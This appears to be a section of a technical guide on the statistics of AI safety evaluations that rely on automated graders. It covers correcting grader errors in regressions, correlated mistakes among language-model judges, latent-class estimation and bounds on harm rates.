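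*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports of AI evaluations state the grader's model and prompt and how evaluators tested it against independent checks. Fiedler adds that evaluators should say which sources of randomness their intervals cover. If a report doesn't say, the width of the interval may suggest which ones it covers. Anthropic's harmless response rate for Claude Fable 5.1 had a margin of error of 0.73 percentage points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is 0.37 points. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, uncertainty about specificity alone would produce a larger standard error unless reviewers had labelled more than 4,000 harmless responses. With a specificity of 0.99, they would need at least 800.

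## Regressions and comparisons that use grader scores

Besides measuring harm, evaluators may regress it on the prompt type or training method, use graded harm to explain which outputs users report, or compare the estimated harm rates of many models. The grader's mistakes distort each analysis differently.

### Corrected outcomes for single outputs

A regression needs an outcome for every output, including those that reviewers never read. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, construct one with a method they call design-based supervised learning. Reviewers label a random subset, and each output has a known, nonzero probability π of selection. A statistical model trained on those labels then predicts the probability of harm, μ̂, from the grade and the output's other characteristics. The corrected outcome is

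ỹ = μ̂ + (R/π)(y − μ̂)

where y is the reference label and R is 1 if reviewers labelled the output and 0 if not.

Since R/π averages 1, ỹ averages μ̂ + (y − μ̂) = y, however bad the prediction μ̂ is. This holds only if an output's own label plays no part in its prediction, so the method splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others.

Only averages of the corrected outcome ỹ are meaningful. In the worked example, the prediction μ̂ is 0.486 for flagged outputs and 0.0055 for passed ones. If reviewers label 4% of outputs, ỹ is 13.3 for a flagged output they find harmful and −11.7 for one they find harmless. For unlabelled outputs, ỹ equals μ̂.

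If every output had a reference label, a linear regression on characteristics x would choose β to solve Σx(y − x′β) = 0. Since ỹ averages y for every output, putting ỹ in its place doesn't change the average of the left-hand side. Solving for β gives

β̂ = (Σxx′)⁻¹Σxμ̂ + (Σxx′)⁻¹Σx(R/π)(y − μ̂)

The first term is the regression of the predictions on x. The second estimates how the prediction errors vary with x, using only the labelled outputs. If the grader raises more false alarms on long outputs, for example, the second term removes the effect of those false alarms from the coefficient on length. For a logistic regression, the analyst replaces x′β with the logistic function of x′β and solves the equation directly, because ordinary logit software usually rejects outcomes outside 0 to 1.

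For the earlier models A and B, which were equally harmful, the flags gave a false gap of 4.75 points. With 10,000 outputs from each model and reference labels for 4% of them, the corrected regression is centred on the true gap of zero, with a standard error of 1.27 points.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, using 90% accurate automated labels without correction produced nominal 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their correction had low bias and proper coverage across 18 datasets. It does not apply when the evaluator has hand labels for an old model's outputs but none for the new model's, because the new outputs had no chance of being selected for labeling.

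*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with PPI and found a trade-off between bias and variance, so neither is always better in small samples. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to fallible reviewers. A random subset of the reviewed outputs goes to adjudication, and a second correction with known weights adjusts the reviewers' labels before those labels are used to correct the predictions.

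### Why an accurate grader still needs validation

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should never put a model's labels into a regression without a validation sample. Let Δ = f − y be the grader's error on an output. Since f = y + Δ, regressing the flags on x gives

β + (the coefficients from regressing Δ on x)

The bias depends on how the errors vary with x, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. Suppose a grader is wrong on 1% of outputs, but all its mistakes are false alarms in one language that accounts for 10% of outputs. Those mistakes raise that language's apparent harm rate by 10 percentage points.

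Ludwig and colleagues prove that a labelling model is safe for every regression only if it reproduces the reference measurement on every text. A single regression needs less, because errors unrelated to its explanatory variables don't bias its coefficients. But researchers need reference labels to check whether the errors are unrelated.

The paper also shows how much estimates can depend on the choice of labelling model and prompt. Five OpenAI models, each with nine prompts, classified financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company. The researchers then regressed stock returns on the labels. The coefficients differed in size and even in sign across models and prompts, although the headlines and returns were the same. Estimates also varied widely when models labelled the policy topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress.

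The remedy is to regress Δ on x in a random validation sample and subtract the resulting coefficients from the uncorrected ones. (The printed formula has a plus sign, which conflicts with the subtraction described in the text.) In simulations with 5,000 bills, of which 250 had human labels, the corrected intervals had close to nominal coverage. The corrected estimates also had a lower mean squared error than estimates from the human labels alone, for every combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt. That advantage may not carry over to rare harms, because the correction gives the grades full weight. Plain PPI does the same, and its error can be larger than that of the labels alone when harms are rare.

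Correction also makes it harder to get a desired result by searching over prompts, since the corrected results from all prompts are estimates of the same quantity. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the validation sample both to choose the prompt with the smallest bias and to correct the estimate, but reusing the labels in this way tends to make the correction too small. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises tuning the grader on separate data.

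Researchers could eliminate measurement error by defining harm as whatever a particular grader flags. But every new grader would then change the definition, and the results would describe the grader's flags instead of the harm the evaluator cares about.

### Graded harm as an explanatory variable

Suppose users report 10% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, so harm raises the chance of a report by 9 percentage points. In the worked example, a regression of reports on flags gives an estimate of only 4.3 points, because about half of the flagged outputs are harmless.

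Regression calibration replaces each flag with the estimated probability of harm. Since that probability is 0.481 higher for flagged outputs than for passed ones, the slope becomes 4.33/0.481, or 9.0 points. The remaining error is Berkson error, which doesn't bias the slope. If the regression includes other explanatory variables, the calibration must include them too, because the error has to be uncorrelated with all of them.

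Calibration assumes that flagged and passed outputs are each harmful as often as they were in the validation sample. If the validation labels were for outputs from an older model with a harm rate of 15%, the probability of harm would be 0.76 for flagged outputs and 0.018 for passed ones, and the estimated effect would be 5.8 points instead of 9. The analyst can avoid this error by recalculating both probabilities from the grader's sensitivity and specificity and the new model's corrected harm rate.

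Calibration also assumes that, among outputs with the same true label, the grader's flags are unrelated to users' reports. Alarming wording could violate this assumption by making both a flag and a report more likely. If users report 3% of the harmless outputs that the grader flags and 1% of those it doesn't flag, the true effect of harm is 8.9 percentage points, but calibration gives 11.1.

An instrument is a variable that changes the harm rate and affects reports only through that change. For example, an evaluator might switch on a safety filter for a random half of requests, which lowers the harm rate from 5% to 2%. The report rate then falls by 0.27 percentage points and the flag rate by 2.55. The usual instrumental-variable estimate divides the fall in reports by the fall in flags, which gives 10.6 points and overstates the effect of harm on reports. This estimate would be correct under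 classical error, but the rate of yes/no flags falls by only J points for each one-point fall in the harm rate. Multiplying the estimate by J, measured in the validation sample, gives the correct 9.0 points.

This correction assumes that the filter doesn't change the grader's sensitivity or specificity. It also fails if the filter affects reports directly, for example because refusals annoy users. But it allows flags and reports to share other causes. In the example with alarming wording, it gives the correct 8.9 points if the mix of harmless outputs stays the same.

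The instrument is much less precise than calibration because the filter changes only a few outputs. Its standard error is about 5.5 points, even with 10,000 outputs in each half of the experiment. Calibration on 10,000 outputs, with a validation sample of 400 randomly chosen and labelled outputs, has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Using only the 400 labelled outputs and their reports would give a standard error of 6.7 points.

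If the labelled outputs are a random sample of those with reports, the analyst can also apply PPI++ to the slopes instead of the averages. Bias in the slope estimated from the flags then cancels, whatever its cause.

### Estimated harm rates across models

Researchers may also regress estimated harm rates on model characteristics, such as size. A model's estimated rate differs from the regression line because its true rate differs from what its size predicts, with variance σ², and because the estimate has sampling error, with variance ωᵢ². The sampling variance is smaller for models with more graded outputs. The total variance around the line is σ² + ωᵢ².

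Researchers often weight each model by 1/ωᵢ². Lewis and Linzer (2005), in *Estimating Regression Models in Which the Dependent Variable Is Based on Estimates*, point out that this treats σ² as zero, as if size explained the true rates perfectly. At a flag rate of 9.25%, the sampling error is 0.92 points for a model with 1,000 outputs and 0.09 for one with 100,000, so the second model gets 100 times the weight of the first. If σ is 2 points, it should get only 1.2 times the weight, because both models differ from the regression line mainly for reasons other than sampling error.

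Weighting by sampling variance makes the slope depend on a few heavily tested models and assumes that they lie almost exactly on the line. The reported standard error can then be far too small. In a simulation with 30 observations, Lewis and Linzer made sampling error account for 70% of the residual variance, which should favour weighting. The weighted slope had a standard deviation of 0.228 across simulations, but its average reported standard error was 0.158. The true figure was thus 44% larger than the reported one. (The text says 144% greater, but the paper's table gives the ratio as 144%.)

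Ordinary regression without weights did better, with a standard deviation of 0.211. A small-sample robust formula gave a standard error of 0.214. The usual weights improved precision only when sampling error made up at least roughly 80% to 90% of the residual variance.

The researchers recommend estimating σ² first. An unweighted regression gives residuals v̂ᵢ, and

σ̂² = [Σv̂ᵢ² − Σωᵢ² + tr((X′X)⁻¹X′GX)] / (N − k)

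where N is the number of models, k is the number of coefficients and G is a diagonal matrix of the sampling variances. The trace term, tr, allows for the part of the sampling error that the fitted line absorbs. The analyst sets a negative result to zero and runs the regression again with weights of 1/(σ̂² + ωᵢ²). In the same simulation, this lowered the standard deviation of the slope to 0.189.

None of these weights removes grader bias, because they change only how much each model counts. Lewis and Linzer assume that each estimate is unbiased and that its error is unrelated to the explanatory variables, but a flag rate also contains the grader's signed error for that model, bᵢ. The estimated slope is off by the slope of bᵢ on size. For example, if larger models write longer answers and the false alarm rate rises by one point with each tenfold increase in size, flag rates rise by 0.95 points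 per tenfold increase even when the harm rate stays at 5%. If bᵢ is unrelated to size, it becomes part of σ², and the standard error accounts for it.

When the grader's error rates are the same for all models, the evaluator can correct the slope by dividing it by J. But any error in the estimated J affects every model's rate, so adding models doesn't average it out. With the 400 random labels from the worked example, the estimated J has a standard error of 6.8 points, or 8% of its value, which adds 8% uncertainty to the slope.

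### Shifted and compressed scores

Many graders give scores, often from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. A shift adds the same amount to every score, while a compressed scale pulls scores towards the middle. The table shows average severity for two models on a 1–5 scale.

| Grader | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 too high for both models | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 too high for B only | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
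| Compressed by a fifth around 3 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

When two models are compared, a shift in grader scores cancels if it is the same for both, but a shift that affects only one creates a gap even if the models are equally harmful. A compressed scale shrinks the gap between models but doesn't create one between equally harmful models. A yes/no grader with fixed error rates works like a compressed 0–1 scale. For example, compressing probabilities by a fifth around 0.5 changes average scores of 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.14 and 0.22, and a yes/no grader with a J of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 10% has the same effect.

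A shift common to both models' scores no longer cancels when the evaluator counts scores at or above a cut-off. Suppose the evaluator counts scores of 4 or more as harmful, and 5% of each model's outputs deserve a 4 or 5, while 10% of A's and 20% of B's deserve a 3. If the grader scores every output one point too high, the measured harm rates are 15% for A and 25% for B, although the true rate is 5% for both.

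Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, model scores from people and automated graders together. In their Bayesian framework, each output has a position φ on a continuous scale, and cutpoints cⱼ divide that scale into scores:

logit P(score ≤ j) = cⱼ − φ

φ = β₀ + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

The grader effect shifts a grader's scores for all models by the same amount, and the grader-by-model effect measures whether a grader favours a particular model. If the analyst leaves out the grader-by-model effect, the estimated model effect includes part of any favouritism. Even when the analyst includes it, the model effect is an average over human and automated graders, so an evaluator who treats human scores as correct should compare the models using the human graders' terms.

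The model also estimates the distances between cutpoints, so they can be unequal. In one example they range from 0.62 to 1.82, so the same shift in φ can change scores by different amounts in different parts of the scale. But all graders share the same cutpoints, so the model has no separate term for a grader that compresses the scale. It would probably treat compression as favouritism, because such a grader scores the most harmful model too low and the safest too high. Separate cutpoints for each grader would help distinguish the two. The paper demonstrates the method only on simulated data, so it doesn't measure how common these biases are.

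In Arawjo's simulations for evalstats, a software package for analysing evaluations, comparisons that used a biased grader often found differences between truly equal groups, even when the grader agreed closely with people. On 1–5 scores, these false positives were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 on standard measures, and their rate returned to the nominal 5% only above 0.99. For yes/no labels, false positives fell as agreement rose, but the rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

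Random noise explains this pattern because it lowers agreement and also makes bias less likely to produce a false difference. Suppose two groups of 100 outputs have the same true mean, but a grader scores one group 0.3 standard deviations too high. If its scores are otherwise exact, their correlation with the human scores is 0.99, and an ordinary test finds a false difference 56% of the time. Adding noise with twice the standard deviation of the true scores lowers the correlation to 0.45 and the rate of false differences to 16%.

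Arawjo also gives a real example with 860 student essays on four topics, scored from 1 to 5 by a panel of six language models. The panel's agreement with human raters was 0.66, which is usually described as substantial. Its scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The main cause was that the panel scored one topic 0.15 points too high. After a PPI correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the labelled essays 300 times, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of draws. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example doesn't show how often such false findings occur.

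### Clustering by prompt and pairing models

Outputs that answer the same prompt tend to be flagged together, which can make the standard error of a comparison either larger or smaller. The clustered version of the sandwich formula allows for this. For each prompt, it adds up x times the residual over all the outputs, and only then squares the total:

Var(β̂) ≈ (Σxx′)⁻¹ [Σ over prompts (Σxv̂)(Σxv̂)′] (Σxx′)⁻¹

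The next table assumes 10,000 outputs in total, a flag rate of 9.25% and a correlation of 0.3 between any two flags on the same prompt.

| Comparison | Standard error if outputs were independent (points) | Correct standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompt types, with 500 prompts each and ten answers per prompt | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| Two models on different prompts, with 1,000 prompts each and five answers per prompt | 0.58 | 0.86 |
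| Two models on the same 1,000 prompts, with five answers each per prompt | 0.58 | 0.48 |

A prompt that attracts many flags raises only one model's rate if the two models answer different prompts, but most of its effect on the comparison cancels if both models answer it. To calculate the paired standard error, the evaluator can subtract one model's flag rate from the other's on each prompt and divide the standard deviation of the 1,000 differences by √1,000. Pairing helps more when the two models' answers to the same prompt tend to be flagged alike. If the correlation between their flags were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the paired standard error would be 0.63 points.

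If the grader treats the two models differently, pairing narrows the interval around the wrong gap without correcting it. Evaluators can also pair the reference labels by choosing prompts at random and having reviewers label both models' answers to each one. Arawjo requires this for paired comparisons in evalstats. With paired labels, if a prompt's wording causes the grader to flag both models' harmless answers, the two errors cancel in the correction as well, which makes the corrected gap more precise.

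These formulas need a reasonably large number of prompts, and a bootstrap isn't a reliable substitute when there are few. In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes/no data, no bootstrap interval reached its nominal coverage even with 100 prompts. For these comparisons, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, whose coverage never fell below 90% in the conditions tested.

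## Using a second grader in place of human labels

Human labels are expensive, so some evaluations use several graders instead. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), for example, counts a response as unsafe when at least two of three safety classifiers flag it. If three graders like the one in the worked example made their mistakes independently, this rule would flag 5.5% of outputs, close to the true 5%. If all three shared half of their false flags and no two shared any of the rest, it would flag 7.2%.

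### A second score as an instrument

The classical remedy for measurement error is to measure twice. In the earlier regression of complaints y on severity x, suppose a second grader also scores every output:

x̂₁ = x + e₁ and x̂₂ = x + e₂

The second score can serve as an instrument for the first, which gives the slope estimate Cov(x̂₂, y) / Cov(x̂₂, x̂₁). If the errors in the two scores are uncorrelated with each other, with x and with the other influences on complaints, the numerator is β·Var(x) and the denominator is Var(x), so the estimate converges to β without any reference labels.

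When each grader's errors have a quarter of the variance of true severity, a regression on one score gives 80% of the true slope. Using the second grader's score as an instrument recovers the full slope if the two graders' errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the denominator of the instrumental-variable estimate also includes half of the error variance, and the estimate is 89% of the true slope. If the errors are identical, the estimate is 80%, the same as without the instrument.

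With yes/no flags, the estimate is biased even if the two graders' mistakes are independent. In the earlier example of user reports, where the true effect of harm is 9 points, using a second grader's flag as the instrument gives 9/J, or 10.6 points. This is the same overstatement as with the randomized safety filter. Multiplying by J would correct it, but J normally comes from validation labels.

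### Error rates without reference labels

A latent-class model estimates J from the flags alone. It treats the true label as an unobserved category and looks for the harm rate and error rates that best explain how often the graders agree. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with two tests and two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions: the populations have different disease rates, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests err independently given the true status. For graders, the third assumption makes the share of outputs that both flag equal to

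θ·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

Two graders can give four combinations of flags, whose shares add up to 1, so each population gives three equations. The unknowns are four error rates, two for each grader, plus one harm rate per population. One population gives three equations for five unknowns, and two populations give six equations for six unknowns. Three graders on one population give seven equations for seven unknowns. In general, k graders need at least k/(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1) populations, a condition that *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* attributes to Hui and Walter.

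Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If both populations have the same harm rate, the second population adds no information. Swapping "harmful" and "harmless" in any solution also gives another solution, which the evaluator rules out by assuming that J is positive.

The calculation is simple when both graders have the same error rates. Let a be the false alarm rate, 1 − Sp, and q the share of outputs that both graders flag. Eliminating θ gives a straight line:

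q = (Se + a)·p − Se·a

Suppose the graders in the worked example label outputs from two models with harm rates of 5% and 15%. Each grader flags 9.25% of the first model's outputs and 17.75% of the second's, while 4.3% and 12.4% are flagged by both. If we plot the rate flagged by both graders against the rate flagged by each, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −0.045. The slope is the sum of Se and a, and the intercept is minus their product, so the flags alone give Se = 0.90 and a = 0.05.

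*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tried the method on two machine-learning classifiers. Three of the four estimated error rates were within about 3 points of the actual ones, but the fourth was 10 points too high.

Even if two graders err independently, their labels on a single population are consistent with a wide range of harm rates. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a grader based on DeepSeek labelled the same 400 responses to harmful requests. Both flagged 36, only Llama Guard flagged 26, only the other grader flagged 13, and neither flagged 325. With independent errors, any harm rate from 8.7% to 21.1% fits these counts exactly. The rate is 8.7% if neither grader misses a harmful response, and 21.1% if neither flags a harmless one.

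### How shared mistakes look like harm

The two graders in the worked example both flag 0.25% of harmless outputs if their errors are independent, and 2.5% if half of each grader's false flags are shared. This overlap raises the percentage of all outputs that both flag from 4.3% to 6.4% for the first model and from 12.4% to 14.3% for the second, without changing either grader's own flag rate.

Under the independence model, the extra agreement counts as evidence of harm. Solving the same equations now gives a false alarm rate of 2.4% instead of 5%, and harm rates of 7.9% and 17.6% instead of 5% and 15%. There are as many unknowns as equations, so the model fits the data perfectly and the fit can't reveal the error. If the graders shared 90% of their false flags, the estimated false alarm rate would be zero and the first model's estimated harm rate would be 10.3%, higher than its raw flag rate.

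Adding a third grader with independent errors doesn't help if the first two still share half of their false flags. The three-grader model also estimates a harm rate of 7.9%. It estimates the third grader's sensitivity as 0.59 instead of the true 0.90, because it counts that grader's correct passes on the shared false flags as misses.

The assumption that each grader has the same error rates on both models matters just as much. If the graders err independently but their specificity is 0.95 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, the estimated harm rates are 9.9% and 30.4%, about double the true rates.

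*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves more generally that if graders' errors can depend on each other in any way, the flags from one population are compatible with every harm rate from 0% to 100%, however many graders there are. The pattern of flags could be the same among harmful outputs as among harmless ones, and it would then carry no information about harm. Assuming that harmful outputs receive at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't rule this out.

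### How often language models make the same mistakes

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also analyse 1,000 texts that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 labelled as toxic or not, with expert-adjudicated labels for comparison. All three models flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic texts. If their errors were independent, this share would be 0.27%, the product of their separate false alarm rates, so unanimous false flags were 16 times as common as expected. All three passed the same 14.2% of the toxic texts, compared with an expected 4.5%.

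Solving the three-grader equations with the paper's published frequencies gives a toxicity rate of 51%, but the true rate was 65%. The estimate is too low because the shared misses outweigh the shared false alarms. GPT-4's flag rate of 56% was closer to the truth, although *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, concludes that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

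Newer models also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between the models' errors. They used 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| Graders | RewardBench: accuracy | RewardBench: error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF: accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF: error correlation |
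|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

In the worked example, two graders that share half of their false flags have a correlation of 0.47 among harmless outputs. On RewardBench, the correlation was no lower between frontier models from different companies (0.42 on average) than within the Gemini family (0.40 on average). Pairing a frontier model with an open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the open-weight models were much less accurate.

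Some of the correlation among the most accurate models could come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each model independently erred on 4% of pairs, the measured accuracy would be 92% and the correlation 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed their main estimate, but that estimate was for open-weight models, which make many more mistakes of their own.

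*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used more reliable labels: the majority answer from 100 people on each of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The Dawid–Skene method, a latent-class model for many raters, hardly improved on a majority vote of the models.

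Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' own answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised this by 7 points and sharing an architecture by 8, but more accurate models agreed more even after allowing for both. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A second grader may therefore favour the same models as the first, as well as raise the same false alarms.

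Asking the same grader repeatedly is even worse than using a second grader. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge each answer ten times. On the balanced half of their benchmark, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. A latent-class model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels.

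Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments. This requires at least five judgments per output for nearly all parameter values. Adding the parameter raised coverage to about 90% on the balanced half. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.75 or more, the model understated the total error rate by at least 10 points. The estimated share of correct answers was also off by 34 points on average when J was below 0.2.

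### Bounds on the harm rate

An evaluator who can't justify assuming that the two graders' errors are independent can still state a range for each error rate and calculate which harm rates are consistent with those ranges. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) took this approach early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody knew exactly how accurate the tests were.

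Suppose the evaluator is confident that specificity is between 0.93 and 0.97 and sensitivity between 0.80 and 1. The Rogan–Gladen estimate rises with specificity and falls with sensitivity, so its extremes are at opposite corners of these ranges. At a flag rate of 9.25%, they are

(0.0925 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07) = 2.4%

(0.0925 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 8.1%

Every harm rate in this range is possible, and none is more likely than another without further assumptions. Allowing for sampling error in the flag rate widens the range to 1.8%–8.9%. The next table leaves out sampling error and shows which assumptions matter most.

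| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | Possible harm rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.80 to 1 | 2.4% to 8.1% |
| At least 0.93 | At least 0.80 | 2.4% to 11.6% |
| 0.93 to 0.97 | Exactly 0.90 | 2.7% to 7.2% |
| Exactly 0.95 | 0.80 to 1 | 4.5% to 5.7% |

As with the standard error of the corrected rate, specificity matters far more than sensitivity.

Stoye recommends setting limits on sensitivity instead of on the share of negative results that are correct, because limits on that share partly determine the answer in advance. For example, if an evaluator assumes that at least 2% of passed outputs are harmful, the estimated harm rate can't be below 1.8% at this flag rate, even if the model is perfectly safe.

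The bounds are valid only if the true error rates lie within the assumed ranges. The earlier model B had a flag rate of 14% and a harm rate of 5%, and the grader's specificity on it was 0.90. The ranges above would give bounds of 7.5% to 14.3%, which exclude the true harm rate.

A second grader can tighten the bounds without an assumption of independence. The evaluator calculates a range from each grader and keeps only the harm rates that fall in both ranges. In the toxicity data, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer obtained a range of 50% to 71% by using each model's own error rates. When they kept only the number of flags per text and averaged the error rates, the range was 35% to 73%. Evaluators should therefore store which grader raised each flag, not only the total. This method makes better use of human labels but still needs them, because the error rates came from labelled texts.

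### Constrained likelihood

Bounds ignore any reference labels the evaluator has for the current model's outputs. The method that Shen and colleagues proposed in April 2026 combines those labels with limits on the error rates. It chooses θ, Se and Sp to maximize

n₁₁ log(θ·Se) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − Se)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)(1 − Sp)) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)Sp) + N₁ log p + N₀ log(1 − p)

The first four terms count the labelled outputs by reference label and then by grade, where 1 means harmful for the label and flagged for the grade. N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of unlabelled outputs that were flagged and passed, and p is the flag rate that θ, Se and Sp imply. The search covers only error rates within the limits.

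Without labels, only the last two terms remain, and they depend on p alone. The likelihood is therefore the same for every harm rate within the bounds, including 2.4% and 8.1%.

The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same model and that the grader's error rates are the same for both. Shen and colleagues also analyse the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. In the worked example, with 400 labelled and 10,000 other outputs, fixing both rates at their true values would reduce the standard error from 0.85 points to 0.33. But setting the false alarm rate one point too high would make the estimated harm rate about one point too low, however many outputs the grader labels. The same error in sensitivity would change the estimate by only 0.05 points. With the correct sensitivity, fixing the false alarm rate reduces the mean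 squared error only if the chosen value is within about 0.8 points of the true one.

Few evaluators know a false alarm rate that precisely, so Shen and colleagues use the 75% credible intervals described earlier. For a typical sample of 400 labels, these would be about 0.93 to 0.96 for specificity and 0.78 to 0.94 for sensitivity. The two intervals would both contain the true rates only a little more than half the time. The theory doesn't cover ranges computed from the same labels as the estimate, so the evidence for this version is experimental.

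That evidence comes from Llama models judging toxic comments and unsafe answers by Alpaca-7B. Adding roughly 10% more labels would achieve the same 9% reduction in mean squared error mentioned earlier. When the researchers grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, the reduction reached about 23% on the comments and was larger on the unsafe answers.
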